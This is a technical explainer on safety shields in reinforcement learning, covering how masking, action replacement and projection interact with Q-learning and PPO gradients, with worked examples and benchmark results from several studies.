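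Jin and colleagues tested this in two small gridworlds with a reward of 50 for reaching the goal, −50 for a collision and −1 per step. In one, new obstacles appear across the route the agent learned in training. In the other, a gate on the route stays closed until the third time step. The table shows the number of steps relative to the shortest possible path, averaged over several starting cells, and the computing time per step. An infinite value means the agent never reached the goal.

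| Method | Path length, new obstacles | Path length, closed gate | Seconds per step, new obstacles | Seconds per step, closed gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna-Q without a shield | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Dyna-Q retrained in the new environment | 1.000 | 1.354 | 0.718 | 0.729 |
| Shield that replaces unsafe actions with "stop" | ∞ | 1.000 | ∞ | 0.747 |
| Predictive shield, $N=0$ | ∞ | 1.073 | ∞ | 0.862 |
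| Predictive shield, $N=1$ | 1.062 | 1.058 | 1.150 | 0.936 |
| Predictive shield, $N=2$ | 1.046 | 1.050 | 1.764 | 0.965 |

The simple shield kept the agent safe from the new obstacles but left it stuck in front of them, because the blocked route still had the highest Q-values. With $N=0$, the agent moved around but got trapped in a loop, probably because the values of the neighbouring cells still reflected the old, open route. One step of lookahead was enough to find a way round. In the gate environment, the simple shield happened to be optimal because waiting was the best action. Jin and colleagues note that it would have done badly if the gate had stayed closed for longer.

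They argue that the local values converge to the best values under the shield if the model is complete, the horizon covers every reachable state and the environment doesn't change. The experiments deliberately use much shorter horizons, so the agent relies on random exploration to escape from loops, which makes its paths about 5% longer than optimal. The grids are also tiny, at most 7 by 7 cells, and going from $N=1$ to $N=2$ already increased computing time per step by about half in the environment with new obstacles.

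## How does a shield change the policy gradient in PPO?

A shield complicates PPO's policy gradient because the formula contains the log-probability of the recorded action, which can be computed under either the base policy $\pi$ or the shielded policy $\pi^+$. PPO's critic learns from the rewards that follow the executed actions, so its estimates already describe the shielded agent. Unlike a masked DQN, PPO has no maximum in its update target that would have to skip the blocked actions.

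The executed actions come from $\pi^+$ in any case. The designer has to decide which of two gradients to compute from them:

$$g^+ = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}\left[\sum_t \Psi_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi^+_\theta(a_t|s_t)\right], \qquad g = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}\left[\sum_t \Psi_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\right]$$

Yang and colleagues call $g^+$ the shielded policy gradient. The other gradient, $g$, is mismatched because it is computed with samples from one policy and the derivative of another. Anyone who puts a shield between an existing PPO program and the environment without changing the learning code gets $g$ by default.

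### The argument against the mismatched gradient

Yang and colleagues argue that $g$ makes PPO off-policy, since $\pi^+$ collects the data while training updates $\pi$. An off-policy policy gradient can converge to an optimal policy only if $\pi^+(a|s) > 0$ wherever $\pi(a|s) > 0$, a condition called coverage. A hard shield violates this condition whenever it blocks an action, because a softmax policy gives every action a positive probability.

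With $g^+$, the policy in the formula is the policy that acts, so the formula has the same form as the ordinary policy gradient and the policy gradient theorem applies. PLPG, Yang and colleagues' method, uses $g^+$ plus a safety term with weight $\alpha$. They argue that the safety term drops out when the shield has perfect safety information, and conclude that PLPG then converges to an optimal policy. That conclusion is a little strong for a neural network. The theorem shows that $g^+$ points in the direction of higher return under the shield, but following it can still end at a local optimum, and the theorem doesn't cover PPO's clipping.

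Coverage matters for learning how well the base policy would do on its own, but someone who deploys an agent with its shield cares about the return of $\pi^+$. The violated coverage condition therefore means that a standard guarantee is missing, but it does not show whether the agent will learn something worse.

Yang and colleagues also state that a rejection-based shield, which makes the agent resample until it proposes a safe action, cannot use $g^+$ because it isn't differentiable. The resampling loop isn't, but it produces the same distribution as masking, which is. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) proves that masking is differentiable. A policy network outputs one number per action, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Masking replaces the logits of blocked actions with a large negative constant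 and leaves the rest unchanged. Each logit therefore passes through either a constant function or the identity function, which are both differentiable, so the masked policy is differentiable too and its gradient is a valid policy gradient. A PPO agent with a hard shield can use $g^+$ as long as the learning code has access to the mask.

### What the mismatch does to the logits

Yang and colleagues don't work out how far apart the two gradients are, but for a softmax policy the calculation is short. If the agent takes action $a$, the derivatives with respect to the logit $z_b$ of any action $b$ are

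$$\frac{\partial \log \pi^+(a|s)}{\partial z_b} = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - \pi^+(b|s), \qquad \frac{\partial \log \pi(a|s)}{\partial z_b} = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - \pi(b|s)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[a=b]$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ are the same action and 0 otherwise. Under a hard shield, a blocked action has $\pi^+(b|s) = 0$ and never occurs as $a$, so its logit gets no gradient from $g^+$. From $g$ it gets $-\pi(b|s)$ times the score $\Psi$ on every step.

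Suppose three actions have base probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the shield blocks the second. The table shows each derivative averaged over actions drawn from $\pi^+$.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 (blocked) | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy $\pi$ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Shielded policy $\pi^+$ | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average derivative of $\log \pi^+$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average derivative of $\log \pi$ | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

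The zeros matter because a policy gradient should do nothing, on average, when every action earns the same score. The mismatched gradient changes the policy even then. In general, if $\bar\Psi(s)$ is the average score in state $s$ under $\pi^+$, the mismatched gradient for logit $b$ equals the correct one plus

$$\bar\Psi(s)\,\big(\pi^+(b|s) - \pi(b|s)\big)$$

This extra term is $\bar\Psi(s)$ times the gradient of $\log P_\pi(\text{safe}|s)$, the log-probability that the base policy picks a safe action. The mismatch therefore acts as an unintended safety bonus, whose weight depends on how well the agent is doing.

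If scores are positive on average, the mismatch lowers the blocked action's logit, so the base policy learns to avoid that action. But it also raises the safe actions' logits in proportion to their base probabilities, regardless of the actions' values. For example, if action 1 returns 1.1, action 3 returns 1.0, and the score is the raw return, the correct average gradient is 0.024 for action 1 and −0.024 for action 3. The mismatched gradient is 0.232 for action 1 and 0.288 for action 3, so the update raises the worse action's logit more because that action was already more likely. In this one-state example, the error shrinks over time because $\pi$ and $\pi^+$ converge as the blocked action's probability falls.

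If scores are negative on average, the error doesn't go away. The blocked action's logit rises, the base policy proposes it more and more, and $\pi$ moves further from $\pi^+$. A shield that makes the agent resample then needs more attempts, averaging 1,000 if only 1 in 1,000 proposals is safe. The shielded policy can also end up suboptimal. With returns of −1 for action 1 and −2 for action 3, the correct gradient leads to a policy that always takes action 1, but following the average mismatched gradient leads to one that takes it only two thirds of the time, for an average return of about −1.33.

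These examples use raw returns as scores. PPO uses advantages, and under the shielded policy the exact advantages average to zero in every state, so the extra term disappears. In the example with returns of 1.1 and 1.0, the average return is 1.04, and after subtracting it both formulas give 0.024 and −0.024. With a perfect critic, then, the mismatched gradient starts each PPO update in the right direction on average. The harm in practice depends on the critic's errors. If the critic underestimates a state, the blocked actions there lose probability in the base policy, and if it overestimates the state, they gain probability. Many PPO implementations subtract the batch mean from the advantages, which makes them average to zero over the batch but not in each state.

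The mismatched gradient is noisier even with a perfect critic, because each sample contributes a gradient to the logits of blocked actions, and these contributions cancel only over many samples.

The correct gradient also has a side effect. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) derives the same zero gradient for masked actions and notes that valid actions with a negative advantage are therefore penalized more than masked ones. After a bad outcome, the update lowers the valid action's logit and leaves the masked action's logit unchanged. This does not affect behaviour while the mask is on, but it means that the base policy's preference for a masked action does not indicate how good that action is.

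The formula for $\log \pi^+$ is the same under a probabilistic shield if the safety probabilities don't depend on the policy's parameters. In the simplified car example, the shield lowers the probability of accelerating from 0.5 to 0.22. On a step where the car brakes, the gradient with respect to the logit for accelerating is therefore −0.22 times the advantage, compared with −0.5 times for the mismatched gradient. This shield never sets a probability to exactly zero, so it satisfies the coverage condition, but the mismatch remains.

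### The probability ratio under a shield

The choice between $\pi$ and $\pi^+$ comes up again in PPO's probability ratio. For a shielded agent, the correct ratio compares the policy that acts now with the policy that acted then:

$$\rho^+_t = \frac{\pi^+_{\text{new}}(a_t|s_t)}{\pi^+_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)} \cdot \frac{P_{\pi_{\text{old}}}(\text{safe}|s_t)}{P_{\pi_{\text{new}}}(\text{safe}|s_t)}$$

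The action's own safety probability cancels because it is the same before and after the update. For a hard shield, the second fraction is the total base probability of the safe actions before the update, divided by the total after it. A program that uses base probabilities throughout omits this second fraction and computes only the first.

Without that factor, PPO clips the ratio of base probabilities instead of the ratio of shielded probabilities. With the earlier base probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the second action blocked, the shielded policy is 0.4, 0 and 0.6. If training changes the base probabilities to 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375, the shielded policy stays the same, so the correct ratio is 1 for both safe actions. Their base ratio is 1.25, which is outside a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, so clipping stops any further increase even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

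The opposite error, in which clipping misses a large change in the shielded policy, is worse. If training changes the base probabilities to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the base ratio for action 1 is exactly 1 and clipping does nothing. But the shielded probability of action 1 has risen from 0.4 to 0.67, a ratio of 1.67. Limiting step size is the main point of PPO, but here the limit doesn't apply to the change in what the agent does. The policy can easily drift this way within one batch because PPO takes many gradient steps on the same data. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, PPO collects 2,048 steps at a time and makes 15 passes over them in groups of 512, or 60 gradient steps per batch.

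A program can also mix the two policies by storing the masked probability when the agent acts and computing the unmasked one during training. The ratio then starts at the total base probability of the safe actions, which is 0.5 in the example. When the advantage is negative, PPO's objective is flat for ratios below 0.8, so the sample contributes no gradient. When the advantage is positive, the gradient raises the base probability of action 1 from 0.2 until it passes 0.48. Because only samples with positive advantages contribute, the bias against blocked actions returns even with a perfect critic.

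To avoid these problems, the program has to apply the same mask in the numerator and denominator of the ratio. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations*, do this for a PPO agent that divides goods among recipients, with a mask that removes any choice that would break a fairness rule. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also use $\pi^+$ in both places. Their agent learns the mask during training, and they keep the mask model frozen during each policy update. If the mask changed between acting and training, it could block an action the agent had already taken, and that action's ratio would be 0. The simplest safeguard is to store each step's mask in the batch, as in a masked DQN's replay buffer.

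### The entropy bonus

To keep the agent exploring, most PPO implementations add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. To do this for a shielded agent, the bonus must use the entropy of $\pi^+$, since the agent explores only through the actions it executes.

The entropy of the base policy can be high even when the agent barely explores. Suppose the shield blocks three of five actions. If the base policy gives each blocked action a probability of 0.267, one safe action 0.2 and the other almost 0, its entropy is about 86% of the maximum, yet the agent takes the same safe action nearly every time. An entropy bonus on the base policy also pushes up the probability of blocked actions when it is low, which works against any tendency of the base policy to avoid them. If the bonus instead uses the entropy of $\pi^+$ under a hard shield, blocked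 actions contribute nothing to it and get no gradient from it.

### Masking and penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón compared correct masking with the alternatives in µRTS, a small real-time strategy game. They masked invalid actions, which have no effect in the game, so the experiment is about learning and not safety, but the mathematics is the same for a mask that blocks unsafe actions.

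The agent has to harvest resources in games of at most 200 time steps. It gets a reward of 1 when a worker picks up a resource and another when the worker brings it back to the base. An action has eight components, including which unit to command. Usually only two units are available, so a randomly chosen map cell contains one with probability 2/16 on a 4×4 map and 2/576, or about 0.3%, on a 24×24 map. The mask covers two components, the unit to command and the target of an attack, so the agent can still choose badly in the other six.

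All agents trained with PPO for 500,000 time steps, and each result is an average over four random seeds. The comparison included three ways of dealing with invalid actions:

- Masking: the mask applies both when the agent acts and in the gradient.
- Masking at sampling only: the agent draws actions from the masked policy, but the gradient uses the unmasked probabilities. Huang and Ontañón call this naive masking.
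- Penalty: the agent has no mask and receives 0, −0.01, −0.1 or −1 for each invalid action.

The table shows the final return and, in brackets, the share of training the agent needed to reach a return of 40. The last column uses the best of the four penalties for each map.

| Map | Masking | Masking at sampling only | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 (8.7%) | 59.6 (11.7%) | 40.0 (14.3%) |
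| 10×10 | 40.0 (11.1%) | 40.0 (14.0%) | 0.5 (never) |
| 16×16 | 40.0 (11.5%) | 40.0 (30.6%) | 1.0 (never) |
| 24×24 | 40.0 (18.4%) | 38.5 (49.1%) | 0.5 (never) |

Penalizing invalid actions worked only on the smallest map. The masked agents found their first reward within about 400 steps on every map, while the penalized agents needed between about 2,000 and 17,000. A larger penalty didn't help. With a penalty of −1 on the 4×4 map, the agents stopped issuing invalid actions but harvested nothing.

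Masking only at sampling gave the highest return in the whole comparison, on the 4×4 map, where an agent learned to cross the map and harvest additional resources. So the mismatched gradient doesn't always lead to a worse policy. But learning slowed sharply as the share of invalid actions grew, and on the largest map it took more than twice as long as with correct masking. The policy also changed far more between updates than in any other setup, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions. Huang and Ontañón warn that this could hurt performance on harder tasks.

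Both findings fit the calculations above. The rewards in this task are never negative, and the gap between $\pi$ and $\pi^+$ is greatest when most actions are invalid. If the program stored masked probabilities and compared them with unmasked ones, part of the divergence would be the gap between the two policies, which exists before training.

### How suppressed actions affect other states

When the gradient lowers the logit of a blocked action in one state, a neural network policy can also become less likely to choose that action in states where the shield allows it, because the same parameters produce the logits for every state. This wouldn't matter much if the policy were a table with separate logits for each state, since the change would only affect a state where the shield blocks the action anyway.

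Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, study this effect in agents without a mask. Consider a corridor that leads to a staircase. The action "descend" is useless in the corridor, so training lowers its probability there. The network represents the corridor and the staircase similarly, so the probability falls at the staircase too, before the agent has ever reached it. They prove a bound for policies whose logits are linear in a fixed set of features. If an action is worse than some valid one in all visited states, and those states have features that overlap with those of an unvisited state $s^*$, then after $T$ updates

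$$\pi_T(a|s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of actions and $K_T$ adds up the suppression from each update. An entropy bonus with weight $\beta$ keeps the probability above $\exp(-r_{\max}/(\beta(1-\gamma)))$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. This is weak protection. For $\beta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a maximum reward of 1, the guaranteed minimum is $e^{-10{,}000}$.

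In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the unmasked PPO agent's probability of descending at a staircase fell from about 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and stayed below 0.01 for over 100 million frames. The masked agent's probability was between about 0.5 and 1. The difference in final returns was much smaller because the unmasked agents eventually recovered. Masking raised the return from 26.9 to 30.4 with the simplest network and from 43.9 to 45.6 with the most complex one. In the easier Craftax-Classic, masking made almost no difference.

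These agents had no mask, so the results don't measure the mismatched gradient directly. But when the average score is positive, the mismatched gradient also pushes blocked logits down in every state where the shield acts, and the shared parameters would carry this effect to other states in the same way. The risk is greatest for actions that the shield rarely allows. For example, a valve that is allowed to open only at a very low water level might hardly ever open, even when it should. The risk is lower for a car that can accelerate on most of the road, because it gets plenty of experience of accelerating.

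### PLPG compared with PPO and a rejection-based shield

Yang and colleagues compared four agents, all based on PPO:

- PPO without a shield or safety sensors.
- VSRL, based on work by Nathan Hunt and colleagues, in which a hard shield rejects unsafe actions and the agent resamples. Learning uses the base policy's probabilities.
- ε-VSRL, a variant they introduce for comparison, which accepts any action with a small probability ε.
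- PLPG, with a probabilistic shield, the shielded policy gradient and the safety term.

The tasks were Stars, in which the agent collects stars on a 15×15 grid with stationary fires; Pacman, in which the fires move; and Car Racing, in which the car should stay off the grass. Each task has an easier and a harder version. In the harder version of Stars, the agent sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell. The harder Pacman has two moving fires instead of one, and the harder Car Racing has a more winding track.

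The shielded agents had either perfect sensors or noisy ones. The noisy sensors were neural networks that output a probability for each possible danger and were over 99% accurate. PLPG used these probabilities directly, while VSRL and ε-VSRL rounded them to 0 or 1.

Every agent trained for 600,000 steps with five random seeds. The first table gives the number of violations throughout training, scaled for each task to lie roughly between 0 and 1.

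| Violations | PPO | VSRL, perfect | PLPG, perfect | VSRL, noisy | ε-VSRL, noisy | PLPG, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Stars 2 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Pacman 1 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Pacman 2 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing 1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
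| Car Racing 2 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

The second table gives the average return over the last 100 episodes, scaled in the same way.

| Return | PPO | VSRL, perfect | PLPG, perfect | VSRL, noisy | ε-VSRL, noisy | PLPG, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Stars 2 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Pacman 1 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
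| Pacman 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Car Racing 1 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Car Racing 2 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

With perfect sensors, violations averaged 0.78 for PPO, 0.58 for VSRL and 0.34 for PLPG across all six task versions. PLPG's returns were about the same as PPO's or slightly higher. Its advantage over VSRL was largest in Car Racing and small in Pacman.

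Yang and colleagues tried to show that rounding noisy sensor readings is harmful. Their results provide little support for this, because VSRL had about as many violations with noisy sensors as with perfect ones. VSRL's disadvantage compared with PLPG must come mostly from something else.

In Car Racing, the most striking case, VSRL with perfect sensors left the track more often than unshielded PPO. The paper reports 18% more violations, which is the difference between the two averages on the 0-to-1 scale. Relative to PPO's average, the increase is about 31%.

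Yang and colleagues attribute this to inertia. The sensors detect grass in front of the car and on either side, but not the car's speed or the friction of the road, so the car can slide onto the grass after an action the shield approved. They argue that when sensors are insufficient, an agent must be able to take slightly unsafe actions to learn, which PPO, ε-VSRL and PLPG allow but VSRL does not.

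Inertia explains why the shield fails to prevent violations, but it doesn't explain as clearly why they would be more frequent with the shield than without it. The second part of the explanation doesn't fit PLPG with perfect sensors either. In Car Racing the safety rule contains no probabilities, so with perfect sensors every action is safe with probability 0 or 1, and PLPG's shield blocks the same actions as VSRL's. The gradient is a more likely cause of at least part of the difference, because PLPG had fewer violations than VSRL even without its safety term (0.58 and 0.32, against 0.84 and 0.67). In theory that term makes no difference with perfect sensors, though it did in these results.

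The comparison somewhat favours PLPG, because Yang and colleagues tried five values of its safety coefficient on each task and kept the one with the fewest violations. They tuned ε-VSRL the same way, with eight values of ε, but PPO and VSRL had no comparable setting to tune. The differences in Pacman are also small for a comparison with only five seeds.

Han and colleagues later used PPO and PLPG as baselines on 16 puzzle tasks, including Sudoku, graph colouring and placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. PLPG had a smaller share of episodes with at least one violation than PPO on all 16 tasks, and its reward was higher on 11 and lower on 4. On 5×5 Sudoku, violations fell from 100% of episodes to 18.3%. But with ten queens, PLPG broke the rule in 98.2% of episodes. Han and colleagues' own method, which learns a hard mask and trains PPO with the masked probabilities, broke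 it in 1.5%.

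## When the shield replaces an action, which action should the agent learn from?

When a shield masks a discrete set of actions, the agent's chosen action is the one executed, but a shield that replaces actions can execute a different one. If the agent proposes accelerating and the shield makes the car brake, the learning algorithm can attribute the outcome to accelerating or to braking. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record such a step. In the table, $a$ is the proposed action, $\tilde a$ is the executed action and $p$ is an intervention penalty. The reward $r$ and the next state $s'$ always come from the executed action.

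| Recording | What the agent stores after an intervention | Name in Krasowski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | $(s, a, r, s')$ | naive |
| Proposed action with a penalty | $(s, a, r-p, s')$ | adaption penalty |
| Executed action | $(s, \tilde a, r, s')$ | safe action |
| Both | $(s, a, r-p, s')$ and $(s, \tilde a, r, s')$ | both |

Researchers have not settled on one answer. Of the 13 general-purpose replacement and projection methods in the survey by Krasowski and colleagues, six train the agent on the proposed action with a penalty, five on the proposed action alone, and two on the executed action.

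A one-step example shows how the recordings differ. Near an obstacle, a car can accelerate, brake or steer. Braking gives a return of 1 and steering gives 2, and then the episode ends. The shield replaces accelerating with braking, and the penalty is 0.5. If a tabular Q-learner keeps trying all three actions, its estimates approach these values:

| Recording | Accelerate | Brake | Steer |
|---|---|---|---|
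| Proposed action | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Proposed action with a penalty | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Executed action | stays at its initial value | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

### Recording the proposed action

Recording the proposed action treats the shield as part of the environment. "Accelerate" becomes, in this state, another name for braking. Krasowski and colleagues write this as a modified MDP, building on work by Nathan Hunt and colleagues. If the shield picks the substitute $\tilde a$ with probability $\pi_r(\tilde a|s)$, the new transition probabilities are

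$$P_\varphi(s'|s,a) = \begin{cases} P(s'|s,a) & \text{if } a \text{ is safe} \\ \sum_{\tilde a} \pi_r(\tilde a|s)\,P(s'|s,\tilde a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the reward changes in the same way. The result is an ordinary MDP, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges here. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same argument and point out two conditions. The shield's rule for picking substitutes must stay constant over time, and the agent must observe the shield's internal state, such as the time since a valve last switched.

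Recording the proposed action works for both learners. A Q-learner can propose unsafe actions and learn what follows, so their estimates don't stay at their initial values and the target doesn't need a mask. In PPO, the base policy generated every recorded action, so its probabilities are correct for both the gradient and the ratio. This avoids the mismatch between $\log \pi$ and $\log \pi^+$ described in the previous section.

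The drawback is that an unsafe proposal inherits the value of its replacement:

$$Q_\varphi(s,a) = \sum_{\tilde a} \pi_r(\tilde a|s)\,Q_\varphi(s,\tilde a) \quad \text{for unsafe } a$$

How much this matters depends on how the shield picks the substitute. With a fixed failsafe action, every unsafe proposal has the same value as the failsafe. If the failsafe is braking and braking is the best action, an unsafe proposal to accelerate ties with it, and the agent has no reason to stop proposing acceleration. With projection, such ties are probably common. A driver in a hurry wants the highest acceleration the shield permits, and the shield reduces every higher proposal to that limit.

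If the shield instead replaces an unsafe action with a random safe one, proposing the unsafe action is worth the average of the safe actions. In the example, that average is 1.5, while steering is worth 2. Unsafe proposals therefore lower the agent's return, which gives it a reason to avoid them unless all the safe actions are equally good.

### Adding an intervention penalty

A penalty breaks the ties. It also leaves the best achievable return unchanged if the agent can propose every action that the shield would substitute, because the agent can then propose those actions directly and avoid the penalty. This condition fails in some of Krasowski and colleagues' experiments, where the agent chooses from a discrete list but the failsafe controller can output any value in a continuous range. An agent that needs a value that isn't on its list can get it only by triggering the shield and incurring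 the penalty.

Penalties from random exploration also affect the two learners differently. Q-learning's target takes the maximum over next actions, so these penalties don't lower the value of earlier states. PPO's critic estimates the return of the current policy, including its randomness. If that policy still proposes unsafe actions near an obstacle, the critic lowers the value of being there, and the agent may keep a greater distance than the shield requires.

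A constant penalty is the same for every unsafe proposal, so it doesn't indicate which direction leads back to the safe actions. For projection, Krasowski and colleagues mention a penalty that grows with the distance between proposal and execution. If the limit is 1 m/s², proposing 3 would then cost twice as much as proposing 2. They also warn that penalties may need careful tuning on other tasks, and that an agent may find a way to exploit them. (The safety coefficient $\alpha$ is a separate device, since it weights a term in the loss and leaves the reward alone.)

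### Recording the executed action

For Q-learning, the executed action gives a valid transition. The car braked in state $s$ and received reward $r$, and the update for braking is the same whether the agent or the shield selected that action.

When an agent learns only from executed actions, it never updates its estimate for an action the shield always blocks. If the estimate for accelerating starts at 5, a greedy agent proposes accelerating every time, the shield brakes every time, and the agent earns 1 instead of 2. Exploration doesn't correct this, because the estimate stays at 5. Masking the update target doesn't help either, because the error is in the agent's choice of action. Recording both the proposed and the executed action fixes the problem, because each intervention then lowers the estimate for accelerating towards 0.5 and also updates the estimate for braking as usual.

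For PPO, recording the executed action causes a more basic problem. Suppose the base policy accelerates with probability 0.5, brakes with 0.2 and steers with 0.3. The car then brakes with probability 0.7 and steers with probability 0.3, for an average return of 1.3. Braking has an advantage of −0.3 and steering has an advantage of 0.7. With an exact critic, the average gradients for the three logits are:

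| Recording | Accelerate | Brake | Steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −0.15 | −0.06 | 0.21 |
| Executed action | 0 | −0.21 | 0.21 |

Most of the braking happened because the agent proposed accelerating, but recording the executed action attributes the bad outcomes entirely to braking. The probability of accelerating therefore initially falls only a sixth as fast. Some samples even make accelerating more likely. After one intervention with an advantage of −0.3, the update raises the logit for accelerating by 0.15 times the learning rate, and other samples have to offset that increase.

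The probability ratio is also wrong. If training changes the base probabilities to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the car still brakes 70% of the time, but the base probability of braking has doubled from 0.2 to 0.4. PPO therefore computes a ratio of 2, when the correct ratio is 1 because behaviour hasn't changed. Clipping doesn't limit this ratio because braking has a negative advantage. Each braking sample therefore pushes the probability of braking down with twice the correct weight. A program can make this worse by storing the executed action with the probability of the proposed one. The ratio for braking is then $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ before any training.

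One fix is to use the true probability of the executed action, 0.7 for braking, in both the gradient and the ratio. On average, this gives the same gradient as recording the proposed action. It is easy with a short list of actions but awkward when the shield projects actions in a continuous space, where many proposals land on exactly the same point on the limit.

The error is larger with continuous policies. PPO usually draws continuous actions from a normal distribution, and the gradient for its mean $\mu$ is $(\tilde a - \mu)/\sigma^2$ times the advantage, where $\tilde a$ is the shield's action. If the mean is 3, the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the shield reduces the action to 1, this factor is −8, compared with 2 or −2 for an ordinary sample one standard deviation from the mean. If the advantage is negative, the update pushes the mean further above the limit.

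Recording both actions doesn't rescue PPO, because half of each pair still has this problem. It also counts every intervention twice in the batch.

### The experiments with corrected actions in Q-learning

Alshiekh and colleagues always update the estimate for the executed action with the real reward. They also discuss updating the estimate for the proposed action, using either a punishment or the same reward as the executed action. Neither option guarantees that the final policy won't propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

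In their ranking method, the agent ranks several actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. One step can then produce several updates. If the agent ranks three actions and none is safe, the shield picks a substitute, and the agent can make an update for each of the three and for the substitute.

They tested this on five tasks:

- In a 9×9 gridworld, a tabular Q-learner had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls. The shielded agent ranked three actions and received a punishment for corrected ones. It learned faster than the unshielded agents and, unlike them, never had a negative total reward in an episode.
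- A 15×9 gridworld added a moving obstacle. The comparison covered lists of one and three actions, each with and without punishment.
- A simulated car had to drive clockwise around a block, using a DQN with softmax exploration. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.
- In the water tank task, both Q-learning and SARSA found an optimal policy with and without a shield, but much sooner with one.
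- In a Pacman-like maze, an approximate Q-learner with a shield cleared the maze from the first episode.

The 15×9 gridworld is the only experiment that tests how the agent should learn from a correction. The agent with three ranked actions and no punishment was the only one to find the optimal path. Ranking probably helps because the shield then usually executes the agent's own next choice instead of an arbitrary substitute.

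The harm from punishment is harder to explain, because a penalty shouldn't change which policy is best. The agents trained for only about 100 episodes, so the punished ones may have needed more training. The result also comes from a single small task. The car, tank and maze experiments all used a single proposed action and no punishment, and none of the five tasks involved a policy-gradient learner.

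### The benchmark of replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues compared the recordings on two control tasks, keeping an inverted pendulum upright and holding a quadrotor drone in place. The drone moves only in a vertical plane, and random disturbances push it around. The shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the system within a precomputed set of safe states, whatever the disturbance.

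They trained DQN and PPO with discrete actions, and PPO, TD3 and SAC with continuous actions. Each of the five was trained with ten random seeds, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the drone. TD3 and SAC are off-policy methods that train a critic from a replay buffer, much as DQN does. They also train a separate policy network to output actions that have high values under the critic.

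Every shielded agent stayed safe. When the trained agents flew the drone without a shield, the three continuous algorithms had violation rates of 0.94 to 0.96. Discrete PPO had no violations, and its reward of −0.11 matched that of the best shielded PPO agent, so a shield isn't always necessary for good final performance on this task.

The next table shows the drone results after training when the agent records the proposed action. Rewards closer to 0 are better, and the numbers in brackets show how often the shield changed an action. Masking has no such rate because a masked agent never proposes an unsafe action.

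| Learner | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | −0.05 (0%) | −0.09 (12%) | −0.15 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 |
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.43 |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.16 |

SAC scored −0.15 with random replacement and −0.20 with projection, with intervention rates of 5% and 52%.

Krasowski and colleagues conclude that replacement performed best on average, which holds for DQN and discrete PPO. With continuous PPO, random replacement did worse than projection, but replacement by a failsafe action did better than both, with a reward of −0.27. The failsafe action was a poor choice for discrete PPO, with a reward of −0.34, so the best substitute depended on the action space. These differences are often small relative to the variation between episodes. For example, the masked DQN's reward of −0.15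 has a standard deviation of 0.16. Krasowski and colleagues also cite an energy-management study by Glenn Ceusters and colleagues in which a failsafe action led to better performance than random replacement.

With all five algorithms, the shield intervened more often under projection than under random replacement. The ties described above could explain this, since projection gives the agent little reason to stop proposing actions beyond the limit. Another possible cause, suggested by Krasowski and colleagues, is that projection puts the system at the edge of what is safe. This often leaves fewer safe actions for the next step, so one unsafe proposal makes further interventions more likely.

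The next table compares the four recordings on the drone task.

| Recording | DQN, replacement | DQN, projection | Discrete PPO, replacement | Discrete PPO, projection | Continuous PPO, replacement | Continuous PPO, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −0.05 (0%) | −0.09 (12%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.39 (23%) | −0.31 (47%) |
| Proposed action with a penalty | −0.06 (0%) | −0.05 (0%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.24 (2%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.33 (44%) |
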